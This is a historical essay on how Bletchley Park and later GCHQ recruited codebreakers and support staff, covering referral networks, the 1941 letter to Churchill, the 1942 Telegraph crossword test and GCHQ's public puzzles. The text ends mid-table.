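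She also sped up work on messages meant only for officers, which the Germans enciphered twice. Colleagues then told her that she had used "pure Dillyismus", a technique of Knox's that she had not heard of. Like Welchman, she had reinvented a method the School already had.

Clarke became deputy head of Hut 8 in 1944. Erskine calls her its longest-serving member and its only female cryptanalyst. Her sex had not stopped Welchman from recruiting her, but it counted against her under the grading system.

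### Newman, Tutte and the attack on Tunny

The attack on Tunny, the German teleprinter cipher, started later and drew on other contacts. John Tiltman, who had joined the School by accident in its early days, recovered a long piece of Tunny key in 1941 after a German operator sent nearly the same message twice with the same settings. Bill Tutte, a young Cambridge chemist who had turned to mathematics, then worked out from that key how the machine was built, though nobody at Bletchley had seen one.

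Tutte had come from Trinity College in 1941 at his tutor's suggestion. The School put him in its research section, which worked on unsolved ciphers. According to a popular story, Turing had already interviewed him for Hut 8 and turned him down. This is hard to check because the staff lists leave out rejected candidates, and Churchill College's summary of the attack on Tunny does not mention a rejection. Without a note of the interview or a first-hand statement from either man, the story is hearsay. If it is true, the mistake did little harm, because another section at Bletchley could use him.

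Max Newman, a mathematician and fellow of St John's College, Cambridge, arrived in 1942. Churchill College says that Patrick Blackett played an important part in recruiting him, but not what Blackett said or whether anyone interviewed Newman. Blackett was a physicist who became the Admiralty's director of operational research that year, applying scientific methods to military decisions. He had worked at Cambridge for much of the time that Newman taught there, so he could judge him as a colleague. Turing also knew Newman and had attended his lectures. Newman had begun his studies in 1915, so he was in his mid-forties, well past the age of 33 that Denniston had considered "too old" in 1937.

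Newman soon saw how machines could do some of the work that Tiltman and Tutte had done by hand. The School gave him a section, known as the Newmanry, and engineers built him machines called Robinsons and later Colossus. Simpson (2010) credits Newman with part of the thinking behind Colossus, but credits the machine itself to Tommy Flowers of the Post Office, who began it on his own initiative. Colossus first ran operationally on 5 February 1944.

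Newman's section needed mathematicians to plan the machines' work and Wrens to run them. It handled only the first stage of deciphering each message. A second section, the Testery, finished the work by hand, mostly with army linguists. Newman's mathematicians could not replace them, because the job required recognising German as it began to appear.

Several of Newman's mathematicians came from other parts of Bletchley. Jack Good had worked on Banburismus in Hut 8, and Rees and Herivel had worked in Hut 6. They had already shown their ability with ciphers, so Newman did not have to rely on a tutor's recommendation.

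Donald Michie was recruited differently. By his own account, he left school hoping to take a Japanese course at Bedford, found it full, and joined a class on ciphers instead. From there he went to Bletchley, where he eventually worked in the Newmanry, though he had been a classics student. He would probably not have been recruited by referral, as he had not yet been to university.

According to an account reproduced by Codes and Ciphers, apparently written by an American army unit, the Newmanry could get top mathematics students from Oxford and Cambridge "whenever it needed men". The writer considered this one of the main reasons for the section's success. He had seen it at work, but he had no similar section with ordinary recruits to compare it with. The Newmanry also had Colossus, which no other codebreaking office had.

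### Whether chess skill mattered

Bletchley had many strong chess players. Alexander was the British champion, and Milner-Barry had played for England and wrote on chess for The Times. James Aitken, the Scottish champion, also worked in Hut 6, and Harry Golombek joined Hut 8. Alexander, Milner-Barry and Golombek had all been playing for England at the Chess Olympiad in Buenos Aires when Britain declared war.

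The School clearly thought chess was a good sign. Gandy says Denniston was looking for chess champions as early as 1938, and the interviewers' question about chess suggests the idea lasted. The School plausibly valued chess because, much like cryptanalysis, it requires following a line of possibilities several steps ahead, dropping it when it fails, and concentrating for hours. Good called Banburismus "a complicated but enjoyable game".

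But Alexander was also a trained mathematician, so his success could be due to chess or mathematics. Milner-Barry is a better test because he was not a mathematician. He wrote in 1993 that he still could not claim to understand fully how the Enigma machine worked. His great contribution was knowing, from careful reading, what German stations usually wrote. His training as a classicist would explain that at least as well as chess does.

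Turing and Clarke also enjoyed chess, but Turing was not a strong player, so codebreakers can't have needed to play well. Interviewers asked candidates whether they played but did not measure how well, so the answers could show at most an interest in puzzles.

Friendship explains more of the recruiting than chess does. Welchman describes chess as a distinction that Milner-Barry and Alexander brought to Hut 6, but he approached Milner-Barry as a friend from Trinity, and Milner-Barry approached Alexander as a friend. Aitken also came through personal contacts. Alan Stripp, who worked at Bletchley and wrote the foreword to Welchman's book, noticed that many Enigma-breakers shared a background in "chess, or Cambridge, or both". Chess and Cambridge overlapped too much for anyone to separate their effects now. Chess probably mostly marked out people who already knew one another, and perhaps also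 people who liked this kind of problem. There is no record of how chess players did compared with other recruits.

### Where referral fell short

Referral was very good at finding a few able people quickly. Hut 6 was ready to decode when Germany attacked Norway in April 1940, about six months after Travis approved the plan, a schedule that left Welchman no time to wait for a public competition.

Welchman's acquaintances were a narrow group. Nearly all the cryptanalysts he names came from Cambridge or his old school. Women joined Hut 6 even faster than men, also mostly through people they knew, but they worked in the rooms that registered messages, stacked sheets and decoded. Joan Clarke, whom Welchman recruited because he had taught her, was the exception. She became a cryptanalyst, and knew of only one other female mathematician doing that work at Bletchley. A woman of equal ability at Manchester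 or Edinburgh had no teacher in his circle to recommend her.

Recommendations were also a poor guide to who could run a section. Smith found that some academics managed people badly, and that the School then looked to business for managers. Eric Jones, a textile factory executive before the war, took a management job at Bletchley because he was good at it. He later headed GCHQ.

Recruits could not easily leave, either, because anyone who knew Bletchley was reading Enigma was too great a risk to send where the enemy might capture him. Welchman remembered young men who longed to fight, and one whose old headmaster called him a disgrace to his school in a letter.

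Michie suffered from this too. Smith describes him sitting in civilian clothes at a briefing full of young women from the air force and feeling their contempt. Later his father, who had no answer when asked at his golf club what his son was doing in the war, asked Michie whether he had considered active service. Michie requested a transfer to the North African desert. His superior, Colonel Pritchard, refused and told him not to raise the matter again, and an official visited his father. The secrecy that made referral necessary also meant recruiters could not have warned any of these men.

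Recruiters also had a limited number of suitable friends. De Grey wrote in 1949 that direct recruiting from universities brought "diminishing returns" as men and women joined the armed forces, and that it caused conflict with the authorities as national recruitment became more organised. The School began to look in other universities, the services and the civil service.

In 1941 the government put C. P. Snow, a Cambridge scientist and novelist, in charge of allocating scientists and mathematicians. Welchman had previously recruited by what he called "piracy", but now had to get his male staff through Snow. He could not tell Snow what Hut 6 did. However, Snow had known him before the war, believed him when he said the work was important, and sent him some very good men.

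## The October 1941 letter to Churchill and the competition for wartime labour

Welchman had to ask Snow for men because by 1941 the School was one of many employers competing for the same people. The armed forces were calling up young men, the radar programme needed anyone good at physics or mathematics, and ministries and factories wanted everyone else. Most of these employers could describe the work they were offering, but the School could not describe its work even to the officials who assigned people to jobs.

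### The Central Register

The Ministry of Labour placed specialists through its Central Register, a list of people with scientific, technical and professional qualifications. Ernest Brown, the minister of labour, told Parliament in November 1939 that representatives of the professional institutions advised on it (Hansard, 1939). According to a Treasury minister's answer in Hansard (1940), a department with a vacancy first tried to borrow a civil servant or recall a retired one. If it found nobody, it reported the vacancy to the ministry, which sent a selection of candidates, and the department appointed one temporarily. An official could easily match a chemist to a chemist's post, but he had much less to go on when the School could tell him little more than that the work was secret and important.

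The register soon ran short of available people. Ernest Bevin, Brown's successor, said in August 1940 that the ministry had filled more than 7,000 posts from it (Hansard, 1940). In November he said that practically all of the 28,423 scientists on the list were occupied (Hansard, 1940). The ministry could now supply a scientist only by finding an employer who could spare him. In May 1941 an MP named Simmonds told Bevin that the register was "running very dry" in some subjects (Hansard, *Retired scientists and technicians*). Simmonds had a reason to exaggerate because he wanted Bevin to appeal to retired scientists, but the government was already trying to train more scientists.

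Radar had caused much of the shortage. According to Parker's *Manpower* (1957), an official history of wartime labour policy, the country suddenly ran short of wireless specialists in the summer of 1940. The War Cabinet gave the problem to Lord Hankey, a minister, who turned to the universities because hardly any radar engineers were free. The universities helped draw up a special radio syllabus and encouraged physics and mathematics students to take it. In June 1941 the government announced bursaries that paid full fees and living costs for students of radio, engineering or chemistry, whatever their parents earned. About 2,000 students received them that October, and officials intended half the awards for radio. A gifted young mathematician with little money therefore had a strong reason to choose radio. The School could not advertise, so it could offer nothing similar.

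The ministry also began to share out students before they graduated. Its technical officers visited the universities and interviewed everyone about to finish a course in a relevant subject. They explained the students' liability for national service and provisionally allocated each one to the armed forces, a government department or industry. Parker approved of this because officers who had met the students could judge them properly and divide them fairly. A fair division probably meant fewer mathematicians for Hut 6, so Snow's willingness to take the School's importance on trust mattered a great deal.

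Parker published his book while Bletchley's work was still secret, so it doesn't show how many people the School recruited through the register. In March 1942 the ministry split the list in two. The Central Register kept highly qualified scientists and engineers, and a new Appointments Register, with thirty-one local offices, took administrators and most other professionals, including linguists. The new offices placed nearly 58,000 people by the end of the war. They also registered many older men, a lot of them retired army officers, who had never held a civilian job and overestimated their abilities.

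De Grey did not date the School's conflict with the recruiting authorities. Smith links it to the wider conscription that Parliament approved in December 1941, but it must have started earlier, because Snow was already at the Central Register by that September and the School's most famous complaint about staff dates from October.

### What the four codebreakers asked for

Churchill visited Bletchley Park in September 1941 to meet the staff and raise their morale. On 21 October Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Milner-Barry wrote to him directly. Turing ran Hut 8, Welchman ran Hut 6, and the other two were senior members of the same sections. Their letter is published as Turing, Welchman and colleagues (2004), *Letter to Winston Churchill*, with an introduction by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

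The four did not ask for more codebreakers. They wanted clerks, typists and Wrens, and they explained what the lack of each was costing.

| Shortage | Effect | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks in the punched-card section | No night shifts, so Hut 8 found the naval keys at least twelve hours late every day | About twenty untrained women clerks at once, and more later |
| Typists for Hut 6 | Some messages from the Middle East had gone undecoded since May | About twenty trained typists |
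| Wrens to test the bombes' results | Staff of both huts did the testing and neglected other jobs | The Wrens whom someone had promised in July |

They gave the third shortage less weight because it had not yet delayed any results. They also warned that the army might call up skilled men in the punched-card section and at the British Tabulating Machine Company, which built the bombes.

The four were asking for about forty people, plus an unspecified number of Wrens. The School had employed 900 at the beginning of the year, so forty more was an increase of less than 5 per cent. A shortage of twenty clerks could hold up Hut 8 because its work went through several stages in order, and a cryptanalyst could not use an index that nobody had updated. A twelve-hour delay was serious because the navy needed to know where U-boats were at that moment.

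The four thought the small number was part of the problem. They wrote that they had tried the normal channels for months, but that such a small section found it very difficult to make the authorities understand how urgent its needs were. Secrecy must have made this harder, because the officials who allocated typists could not know what the typists would be typing, and a request for twenty would have looked minor beside those of the army or an aircraft factory. The School even used a disguised postal address, and a copy of the file, *Alan Turing letter* (1941), shows that the four headed the letter "Room 47, Foreign Office", with Bletchley Park in brackets below.

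They took care to protect Travis, Denniston's deputy, who ran the work on Enigma. They praised his "energy and foresight" and wrote that they did not know who or what was responsible for their difficulties. They did not mention Denniston, or Menzies, the head of the SIS, who was also director of the School. Their tact towards Travis may explain why they told Churchill that they were "well supplied" with bombes, although there had been only about six that summer.

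Milner-Barry took the letter to London. In a 1986 account that Copeland quotes, he remembered getting into a taxi at Euston station and asking for 10 Downing Street, hardly able to believe what he was doing. He did not see Churchill, but handed the letter to an aide whom he later identified as Brigadier Harvie-Watt, Churchill's parliamentary private secretary. Harvie-Watt was puzzled about who Milner-Barry was but promised to deliver the letter.

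### "Action this day" and its results

Churchill replied the next day with a handwritten note to General Ismay, his chief military assistant. "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority," he wrote, and told Ismay to report when this was done. A red sticker attached to the note read "Action this day", according to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*.

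Ismay told the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty department responsible for the Wrens to give Bletchley's staff requirements extreme priority. On 18 November, four weeks after the letter, he reported to Churchill that Menzies was satisfied with the efforts being made. Menzies had told him that Bletchley was getting its staff very rapidly, though the process was not quite complete.

Ismay's report contains no numbers, so it is not clear how many of the clerks and typists had arrived by then. It also relies on Menzies, who had good reason to tell the Prime Minister that the problem was nearly over. Milner-Barry's memory supports Menzies. He wrote that almost from that day "the rough ways began miraculously to be made smooth", that staff shortages eased and that bombes arrived faster. But he was writing 45 years later, after learning about Churchill's note, which may have encouraged him to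 connect these improvements to it. In 1941 the four had not complained about the supply of bombes, and the manufacturer was increasing production anyway.

The School's staff roughly quadrupled between early 1941 and March 1943, but Churchill's order can explain only part of this. The government had begun registering women for war work in March 1941 and extended conscription that December, so far more women would have been available in 1942 even without the letter. The signatories expected to get their staff "in the long run" and were mainly trying to avoid losing more months, which the letter very probably achieved. Ismay's instruction may also have had a longer-lasting effect, because it covered Bletchley's staff requirements in general, and these soon included hundreds of Wrens. It is unknown how long officials kept treating the School as an extreme priority.

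Churchill's order was less useful for finding cryptanalysts. A minister could direct typists to Bletchley, but nobody had a list of people with a talent for ciphers. In January 1942, a newspaper crossword competition gave recruiters one more place to look.

### Compulsory interviews and recruits in uniform

Once Britain had conscription, the government could also compel people to work for the School. In Hansard (1941), Bevin explains one such power, Regulation 58A of the wartime defence regulations. It let his officers direct anyone to do any work in the United Kingdom that he or she was capable of doing. He said they used it to supply urgent work with labour and to make proper use of people with special skills.

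Smith found that Ministry of Labour officials were also told how to handle candidates who did not want to go to Bletchley. They were to make people of high quality attend an interview, "under Defence Regulation 80b if necessary", and to put forward anyone with suitable qualifications, whether or not the candidate wished to be considered. Friends and tutors had once persuaded candidates to join, but now an official the candidate had never met could order him to an interview about a job that neither of them could discuss.

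Smith attributes the instructions to the work's low appeal. To someone who knew nothing about codebreaking, the job looked like a Foreign Office desk post at a time when other young men were fighting. He does not say how often officials used the regulation, and the threat of it may have been enough. Interviews also let the School reject plainly unwilling candidates, which mattered because the work required months of patient concentration.

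The School also took people from the armed forces, and sometimes it preferred to put a civilian into uniform first. The army would enrol a man and immediately lend him to Bletchley, where he remained a soldier. This was convenient because conscription already gave the services a claim on most young men. By June 1942, 37 per cent of the School's staff were in uniform. In January 1945 the services supplied 5,599 of the people at Bletchley Park, about 63 per cent, many of them women.

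Most of the uniformed men were not ordinary soldiers. At first, officers chose when to wear uniform, and the School encouraged them not to, because they did the same work as civilians and differences in dress might cause friction. A visiting admiral failed to spot any Wrens and returned to London annoyed about discipline. De Grey admitted that the low standard of military behaviour was "galling to regulars".

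The military was stricter outside the gates. When lodgings in the area ran out, the army and air force built camps on the edge of the park and ran them by normal military rules, with staff who knew nothing of the secret work. Asa Briggs, a Cambridge graduate who later became a well-known historian, got into trouble with a lieutenant there for folding his blankets badly.

### Unequal pay for the same work

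The School's better civilian posts paid well. In 1942 it sought three people to translate Italian messages, offering the rank of temporary senior assistant at £600 a year, the same salary as the dons of 1939. It asked for "first-class Italian and first-class intelligence" as well as leadership. For comparison, an assistant secretary at the Treasury, a fairly senior official, earned between £1,150 and £1,500 in 1945.

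The School's staff had several employers, and their pay depended on which one they worked for. Civil servants generally earned less than members of the armed forces of equivalent standing, so two men could do identical work at the same table for very different pay. Career officers also had a grievance, because academics entered the army at a fairly high rank and drew the same salary as officers who had spent years earning theirs. Under civil service rules, women like Joan Clarke earned less than men with similar qualifications.

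The problem was worst for ordinary soldiers whom the School used as cryptanalysts and translators. A private's pay did not depend on how difficult his job was. The army set the rates, so the School could not raise his pay itself and instead had him promoted very quickly. Briggs joined the army as a private in 1941 and came to Bletchley in 1942. He soon became a regimental sergeant major, one of the highest ranks below commissioned officer, which normally took many years to reach. In 1945, after leaving Bletchley, Briggs remarked that people were treating him as a "real" sergeant major.

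Rapid promotion helped individuals, but it gave the career soldiers more to resent and did nothing for the civilians. Smith found that managers were still struggling with equal pay at the end of the war and never solved it.

### Why Denniston lost his command

Travis became head of Bletchley Park in February 1942, when Denniston moved to London with the diplomatic staff. Coldspur describes this as effectively a demotion for Denniston, who kept the title of deputy director but only on the civil side. Travis became deputy director for the services' work, then full director in 1944.

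According to Smith, Keith Jeffery, the official historian of MI6, linked the change directly to the letter, which told the Prime Minister that the School's managers had not been able to get it forty clerks and typists. Smith accepts this but also points to the quarrels over the scarce bombes. He describes the result as close to a bureaucratic civil war, which also brought down several of Denniston's contemporaries. Bletchley Park's biography of Denniston suggests that the letter exposed an existing weakness. It describes a reserved man who had got on badly with Menzies since 1939, had little influence in Whitehall, and managed in a way that did not suit a fast-growing staff.

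The dates fit the broader explanations better. Menzies told Churchill in November that the shortage was nearly over, yet Denniston stayed in his post until February. If the shortage of clerks had been the only complaint against him, he would have been safer by then than in October. Churchill's note to Ismay was about staff and did not criticise Denniston. But Menzies must have remembered that four of his own people had bypassed him as well as Denniston, and the letter praised only one manager, who then got Denniston's job. The letter probably hastened a change that the quarrels had already made likely.

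Denniston was not solely to blame for the shortages. Smith points out that the School's staff had grown greatly under him, and he had no control over the labour authorities who turned down its requests. Menzies had more influence in Whitehall and had not solved the problem either, but he remained head of the SIS and was knighted in January 1943.

The National Archives reports that the letter caused tension at Bletchley and that its signatories became known as the "wicked uncles". Milner-Barry recalled that when he met Denniston in a corridor a few days later, Denniston made a wry remark about the signatories' unorthodox behaviour. But Milner-Barry thought him "much too nice a man to bear malice".

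### Germany's separate codebreaking offices

Despite its quarrels, Britain had one organisation that attacked the ciphers of every enemy service. In Germany, the armed forces high command, army, navy, air force and Foreign Office each had a codebreaking office, and Hermann Göring controlled another, which also tapped telephones. According to Smith, the historian R. A. Ratcliff's 2006 book on Enigma, *Delusions of Intelligence*, attributes Bletchley's success to centralisation and to the School organising its work as a production line.

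Centralisation made it easier to use scarce people well. Rees and Herivel could move from Enigma to Tunny because Bletchley was attacking both. Hut 6 and Hut 8 could share bombes, though they argued bitterly about them, and one punched-card section served both huts. The School could also make a single case for staff, and when Churchill intervened, Ismay had to deal with only one set of requirements. The separate German codebreaking offices had to compete with one another, as well as with the army, for mathematicians and linguists.

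Even so, the comparison cannot show how much centralisation helped. The two countries were attacking different ciphers, and Britain had built on earlier Polish work on Enigma. The German navy's small office read much of the Allied convoy traffic for long periods until 1943 without a central organisation. Britain's system was not completely centralised either, since the School depended on the separate Y Service for its messages and on several ministries for its staff.

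### The School's proposal for peacetime

The School had to argue for staff again at the end of 1945, when the war was over and Britain was nearly bankrupt. Michael Herman, a former GCHQ officer, studied the negotiations in a chapter published with Schaefer (2024), *Recruitment in 1945 and ‘Peculiar Personal Characteristics’*. J. I. C. Crombie managed staff and finance at the Foreign Office, and A. J. D. Winnifrith was responsible at the Treasury for controlling the Civil Service's costs and staff numbers.

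| Grade | Posts in 1939 | Posts proposed for peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Officer grade | 35 | 260 |
| Subordinate staff | 133 | 750 |
| Total | 168 | 1,010 |

The proposed size was about a ninth of the wartime maximum (8,902, according to the correspondence) but six times the School's size in 1939. The number of officer-grade posts would rise more than sevenfold.

Herman writes that the two officials supported the proposal, although a historian might expect them to sneer at it and cut everything by half. Crombie's support is perhaps less surprising, since the School belonged to his department. Winnifrith's job was to keep numbers down, as his Treasury predecessors had done in the 1930s. The most likely reason for the change is that the School now had six years of results to show the few officials who could be told about them.

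GCHQ went back to the universities for much of its senior staff. A later paper released by the NSA, its American counterpart, explains how GCHQ dealt with secrecy. It told members of the Oxford and Cambridge appointments boards, which helped students find work, what it really did and gave them a tour. Former Bletchley staff who now taught at British universities could also look out for promising recruits. Candidates still learned little about the work beforehand, but they now sat tests. GCHQ used the results to check the other evidence about a candidate, though it was unlikely to take anyone who did very badly.

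## The Daily Telegraph crossword test of January 1942

Towards the end of 1941 the Daily Telegraph printed its 5,000th crossword, and some readers began writing in to complain that the puzzles were too easy, according to Oxford University Press' *Clues, code-breaking, and cruciverbalists*. A Mr Gavin disagreed, claiming that nobody could finish one in twelve minutes, and the paper held a supervised test to settle the matter, with £100 at stake.

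Gale's *Cracking the Enigma Code* describes the test from the *Telegraph*'s own reports. On Saturday 10 January 1942 the editor, Arthur Watson, brought 25 people to his Fleet Street newsroom and gave them a puzzle drawn from a hat. Five finished in time. The journalist Michael Smith (1998) adds names and times. A Mr Chance from Orpington in Kent finished first, in 6 minutes 3.5 seconds, but was disqualified for misspelling a word. Of the remaining four, F. H. W. Hawes of Dagenham won in just under eight minutes, and Vera Telfer of north London took 10 minutes 39 seconds.

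Mr Gavin was wrong, and the £100 went to a fund for the armed services. The Telegraph printed a photograph of the competitors on Monday 12 January and the puzzle, number 5,062, the next day. A few weeks later the War Office wrote to some of the competitors.

### Stanley Sedgewick

Only one competitor's story is known in any detail. Stanley Sedgewick failed the test because he was one word short when the bell rang. He told Michael Smith he had been disappointed, because he had solved that day's published puzzle in under twelve minutes on the train to Waterloo.

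Several weeks later Sedgewick received a letter marked "Confidential" inviting him to see Colonel Nichols of the General Staff "on a matter of national importance". Nichols ran MI8, the branch of military intelligence that dealt with Bletchley Park. Sedgewick remembered being told at the meeting, in politer words, that "chaps with twisted brains like mine" might suit a particular kind of war work.

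He passed the interview and went to the School's training centre in Bedford, which local people called "the Spy School". The School made him a temporary junior assistant, a lower grade than it offered translators of Italian that year. He worked on German weather codes in the Air Section. He knew that the results went into forecasts for Bomber Command, but learned only after the war that their most important use was in breaking German naval Enigma. The reports presumably helped because the same report could also appear in an Enigma message, where codebreakers could use its known wording as a crib.

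Bletchley Park's *A Bletchley Alphabet*, a comic alphabet that staff wrote at the end of the war, supports part of Stanley Sedgwick's story. The verse for S is about a "Sedgwick" who ran the dances and looked a little like Fred Astaire, and a note identifies him as Stanley Sedgwick of the Air Section. This confirms where he worked, but the only evidence of how he got there is his own recollection, which Michael Smith published more than fifty years after the contest.

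### Conflicting accounts of the contest

Later writers disagree about who thought of the contest and how many codebreakers it produced. Friedlander and Fine (2016), psychologists who study crossword solvers, mention one of the more dramatic versions in passing in *The Grounded Expertise Components Approach*. In it, MI6 placed a discreet notice in the Telegraph asking whether anyone could solve the crossword in less than twelve minutes.

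| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's challenge led to the contest | Gale | The Telegraph's reports of January 1942 |
| Someone asked the paper to hold it to find recruits | Michael Smith | None |
| MI6 advertised for solvers | Friedlander and Fine | Later writers |
| The War Office invited a man who had not finished | Michael Smith | Sedgewick's own account |
| All four valid finishers became codebreakers | Gale | None |
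| Six of the 25 entrants became codebreakers | Friedlander and Fine | Later writers |

The contest most likely began as a newspaper stunt that military intelligence noticed. Michael Smith gives two accounts of its origin in the same article. He first writes that somebody asked the Telegraph to organise the competition, but then that intelligence chiefs spotted a source of talent when the letters about the 5,000th puzzle appeared. The second account is consistent with officers either suggesting a contest after reading the letters or waiting for the results.

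The dates fit his idea that Churchill's order to give Bletchley the staff it needed had sent officers looking for new sources of recruits. At six puzzles a week, the paper would have published its 5,000th around the beginning of November 1941, less than two weeks after the order. But it would have reached that number then anyway, so the timing does not show that anyone in intelligence prompted the letters or the contest.

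Gale's author suspects that the Telegraph knew more than it admitted. He points to the photograph, which seems a lot of attention for a minor event, and to the paper's grand language in offering the puzzle "to the world". Newspapers promote their own competitions, though, so neither is surprising. The photograph is, if anything, evidence against a plot, because a secret organisation would hardly want its possible recruits' faces in a national newspaper. Newstalk's *How crossword puzzles won the Second World War* says that British intelligence was secretly watching the contest. Officers may have been doing so, but they could also have got the names from the paper afterwards.

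The claim about MI6 is probably a mistake. Nichols belonged to the War Office, but the head of MI6 was also director of the School, so a later writer could easily have confused the two organisations. Spyscape's *Can you solve Britain's toughest spy puzzle* makes the even less likely claim that the School itself devised cryptic crosswords at the outbreak of war to test recruits, and gives no source. That story may have started because some of the School's interviewers asked candidates whether they did crosswords.

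The number of recruits is less certain. In Gale's account, the War Office wrote to the four successful competitors, but this can't be complete because it leaves out Sedgewick. Michael Smith writes that every participant was approached and that those who agreed went to Bletchley, but he doesn't say how many agreed. The figure of six could mean the five people who finished in time, including Mr Chance, plus Sedgewick, but this is a guess. Only Sedgewick's recruitment is supported by first-hand testimony.

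Even if all 25 entrants had joined, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of the nearly 3,800 people at Bletchley Park in March 1943. Nigel de Grey attributed 60 high-grade recruits in the early period alone to direct contact with universities and schools. When the host of Anglotopia asked Christopher Smith about the popular image of dons doing crosswords, he called it "both accurate and also very misleading". Such people did work at Bletchley, he said, but probably numbered in the hundreds, while the thousands who worked there were mostly women aged 18 to 25.

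The crossword has nevertheless become one of the best-known stories about Bletchley's recruiting. The film *The Imitation Game* (2014) shows Joan Clarke winning her place through a crossword competition, but she had already been at Bletchley for a year and a half when the Telegraph held its test.

### What a crossword can show about a codebreaker

It was reasonable to send the letters to Sedgewick and others, because solving a British cryptic crossword is a little like breaking a code. A clue usually has two parts, a definition of the answer and disguised instructions for building it. Friedlander and Fine give the example "Active women iron some skirts and shirts", with nine letters. The definition is "active women". "Iron" is the metal, whose chemical symbol is FE, "some skirts" are MINIS, and "shirts" are T-shirts, or TS. Together they spell FEMINISTS.

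The solver has to ignore what a clue seems to mean, guess at its hidden structure, and drop the guess if the letters don't fit. Crossing answers share letters, so each solved clue helps to check the next. A cryptanalyst testing a crib against an intercepted message worked in a similar way.

Research suggests that modern solvers are an able group. The university where Friedlander and Fine work reported that 28 experienced solvers had above-average fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems (University of Buckingham, *Cryptic Crossword Solvers Show Excellent Problem Solving Abilities*, 2013). The two psychologists also surveyed more than 800 solvers. Over 80 per cent had degrees, although most had reached university age when only about a tenth of people went (University of Buckingham, *It's not just about the words*, 2016). Among the strongest solvers, 31.6 per cent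 worked in computing, compared with 20.6 per cent of casual solvers.

These results don't show that crosswords are a good test for codebreakers. None of this research measured codebreaking, and educated people may be more likely to take up cryptic crosswords. Practice also matters a great deal, because solvers have to learn the conventions of the clues. Friedlander and Fine describe an earlier study in which 12 good solvers and 12 people who did not do puzzles performed very similarly on a set of word tasks. The researchers had expected the solvers to do better, and concluded that much of their skill lay in knowing those conventions.

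Because of the twelve-minute limit, the test also measured speed. Solvers get twelve days for some very hard crosswords, which is closer to the patient work most cryptanalysts did. A crossword is not a work-sample test, in which a candidate does part of the actual job. The practical test that the Post Office engineer H. L. Swatton took was much closer to one.

An invented example shows how much a recruiter can learn from a puzzle like this. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest and 10 of them would make good codebreakers. Suppose also that the puzzle is fairly accurate, passing 6 of the 10 good candidates and only a tenth of the others, which is 99 out of 990.

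| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would make good codebreakers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Would not | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 people who pass, 6 would be good at the job. That is about 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all entrants, so someone who passes is nearly six times as likely to be suitable as the average entrant. But a recruiter who hired everyone who passed would still be wrong 99 times out of 105, because unsuitable entrants greatly outnumber suitable ones, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the passes.

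Interviewing an unsuitable candidate is a much smaller mistake than hiring one. A recruiter who interviewed 105 entrants at random would expect to meet one good candidate, while one who interviewed 105 entrants who had passed the puzzle would expect to meet six. If the interview were as accurate as the puzzle and its mistakes were unrelated to the puzzle's, between 3 and 4 of the 6 good candidates would pass it, along with about 10 of the other 99. About 27 per cent of those who passed both would then be suitable. A training course could identify the unsuitable people who remained. Sedgewick was interviewed and then trained at Bedford before he got his post.

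The example also explains why it means little that many codebreakers liked crosswords. "We were very good at crosswords," one veteran told the Bletchley historian Sinclair McKay in an interview (McKay, *Telegraph crossword*). In the invented contest, 60 per cent of good codebreakers pass the puzzle, but only 6 per cent of those who pass are good codebreakers. The veteran's remark is evidence about the first figure, but a recruiter needs to know the second.

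The share of passers who are suitable depends heavily on who enters. If 100 of the 1,000 entrants were suitable, 60 of them and 90 of the other 900 would pass the same puzzle, so 40 per cent of those who passed would be suitable. Welchman had this advantage when he picked from students he had taught, because they were already a promising group.

The puzzle also misses 4 of the 10 good candidates. A strict twelve-minute limit would have ruled out Sedgewick, but whoever chose the names for Nichols did not apply one. With only 25 entrants, the War Office could consider someone who had nearly finished.

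### GCHQ's public puzzles

GCHQ, the School's successor, has used puzzles much more openly. In November 2011 it launched a website with no sign of who owned it, only a grid of 160 pairs of letters and numbers and the words "Can you crack it?". It revealed in December that it was behind the site. According to The Register's *Codebreakers find evidence for hidden puzzle in GCHQ challenge* (2011), the agency wanted to interest people outside its usual graduate programme. Defence IQ's *Bletchley Park 2.0* reported that the site directed anyone who submitted the right answer to an application for a £25,000 post.

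The puzzle had three parts, and several people broke it independently. But the administrators had not hidden the solution page, so people could also find it with a search engine, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out in *GCHQ Hacking Contest* (2011). A correct answer was therefore weak evidence of skill, and it became weaker after Gareth Owen, a computer scientist at the University of Greenwich, posted a detailed explanation online.

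This mattered less than it might have, because GCHQ said the puzzle would not be the only factor in getting a job, according to The Blaze's *Is this the coolest job audition ever* (2011). It also planned to vet applicants and reject anyone who had hacked illegally. GCHQ told AFP that people who enjoyed the challenge might have suitable skills, "yet they may not understand how they could apply them" at GCHQ (*Code-cracking puzzle for wannabe British spies*, 2011). The puzzle was partly an advertisement, which the wartime School could not have placed.

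A later GCHQ puzzle, "Can You Find It?", hid a series of codes around the web in 2013, and the competition site received over 400,000 visits. About 1 per cent of visitors solved it, according to Vigilance's *GCHQ code cracking challenge reveals a pool of talents*. That would be about 4,000 people, or fewer if many visited more than once. The solvers included a 13-year-old boy, who was too young to apply. GCHQ's head of resourcing said the results had revealed "a lot of undiscovered talent", but she did not say how many people GCHQ hired.

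GCHQ's 2015 Christmas puzzle was harder. Some 600,000 people started it and 30,000 reached the last stage, according to The Register's *Ducks, Lord of the Rings, movies and maths* (2016). GCHQ named three winners, though none had got everything right. Each received a paperweight and a biography of Turing. GCHQ still sets puzzles for the public, including seven on its Christmas card for 2025.

GCHQ does not seem to have published how many people any of these contests brought in. The best evidence is a remark by "Colin", the unofficial chief puzzler, quoted by Spyscape. He recalled that the winner of a difficult GCHQ puzzle in a national newspaper "did subsequently join the department" and now helps to set the puzzles.

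## Recruiting thousands of machine operators and clerks, 1942 to 1945

The School recruited several hundred people through friends, tutors and the Telegraph crossword, but its staff grew from 1,584 in March 1942 to more than 10,000 in December 1944. Most of the newcomers came through the armed forces, the women's services and government departments, as other wartime workers did. By the end of the war about three-quarters of the staff were women.

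### Staff numbers by group

Most of the women in uniform belonged to the Wrens or to the Women's Auxiliary Air Force (WAAF). Smith takes the numbers for both from the School's weekly staff returns, and his article *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014) gives the totals for 1942 and 1943.

| | March 1942 | December 1942 | December 1943 | Winter 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
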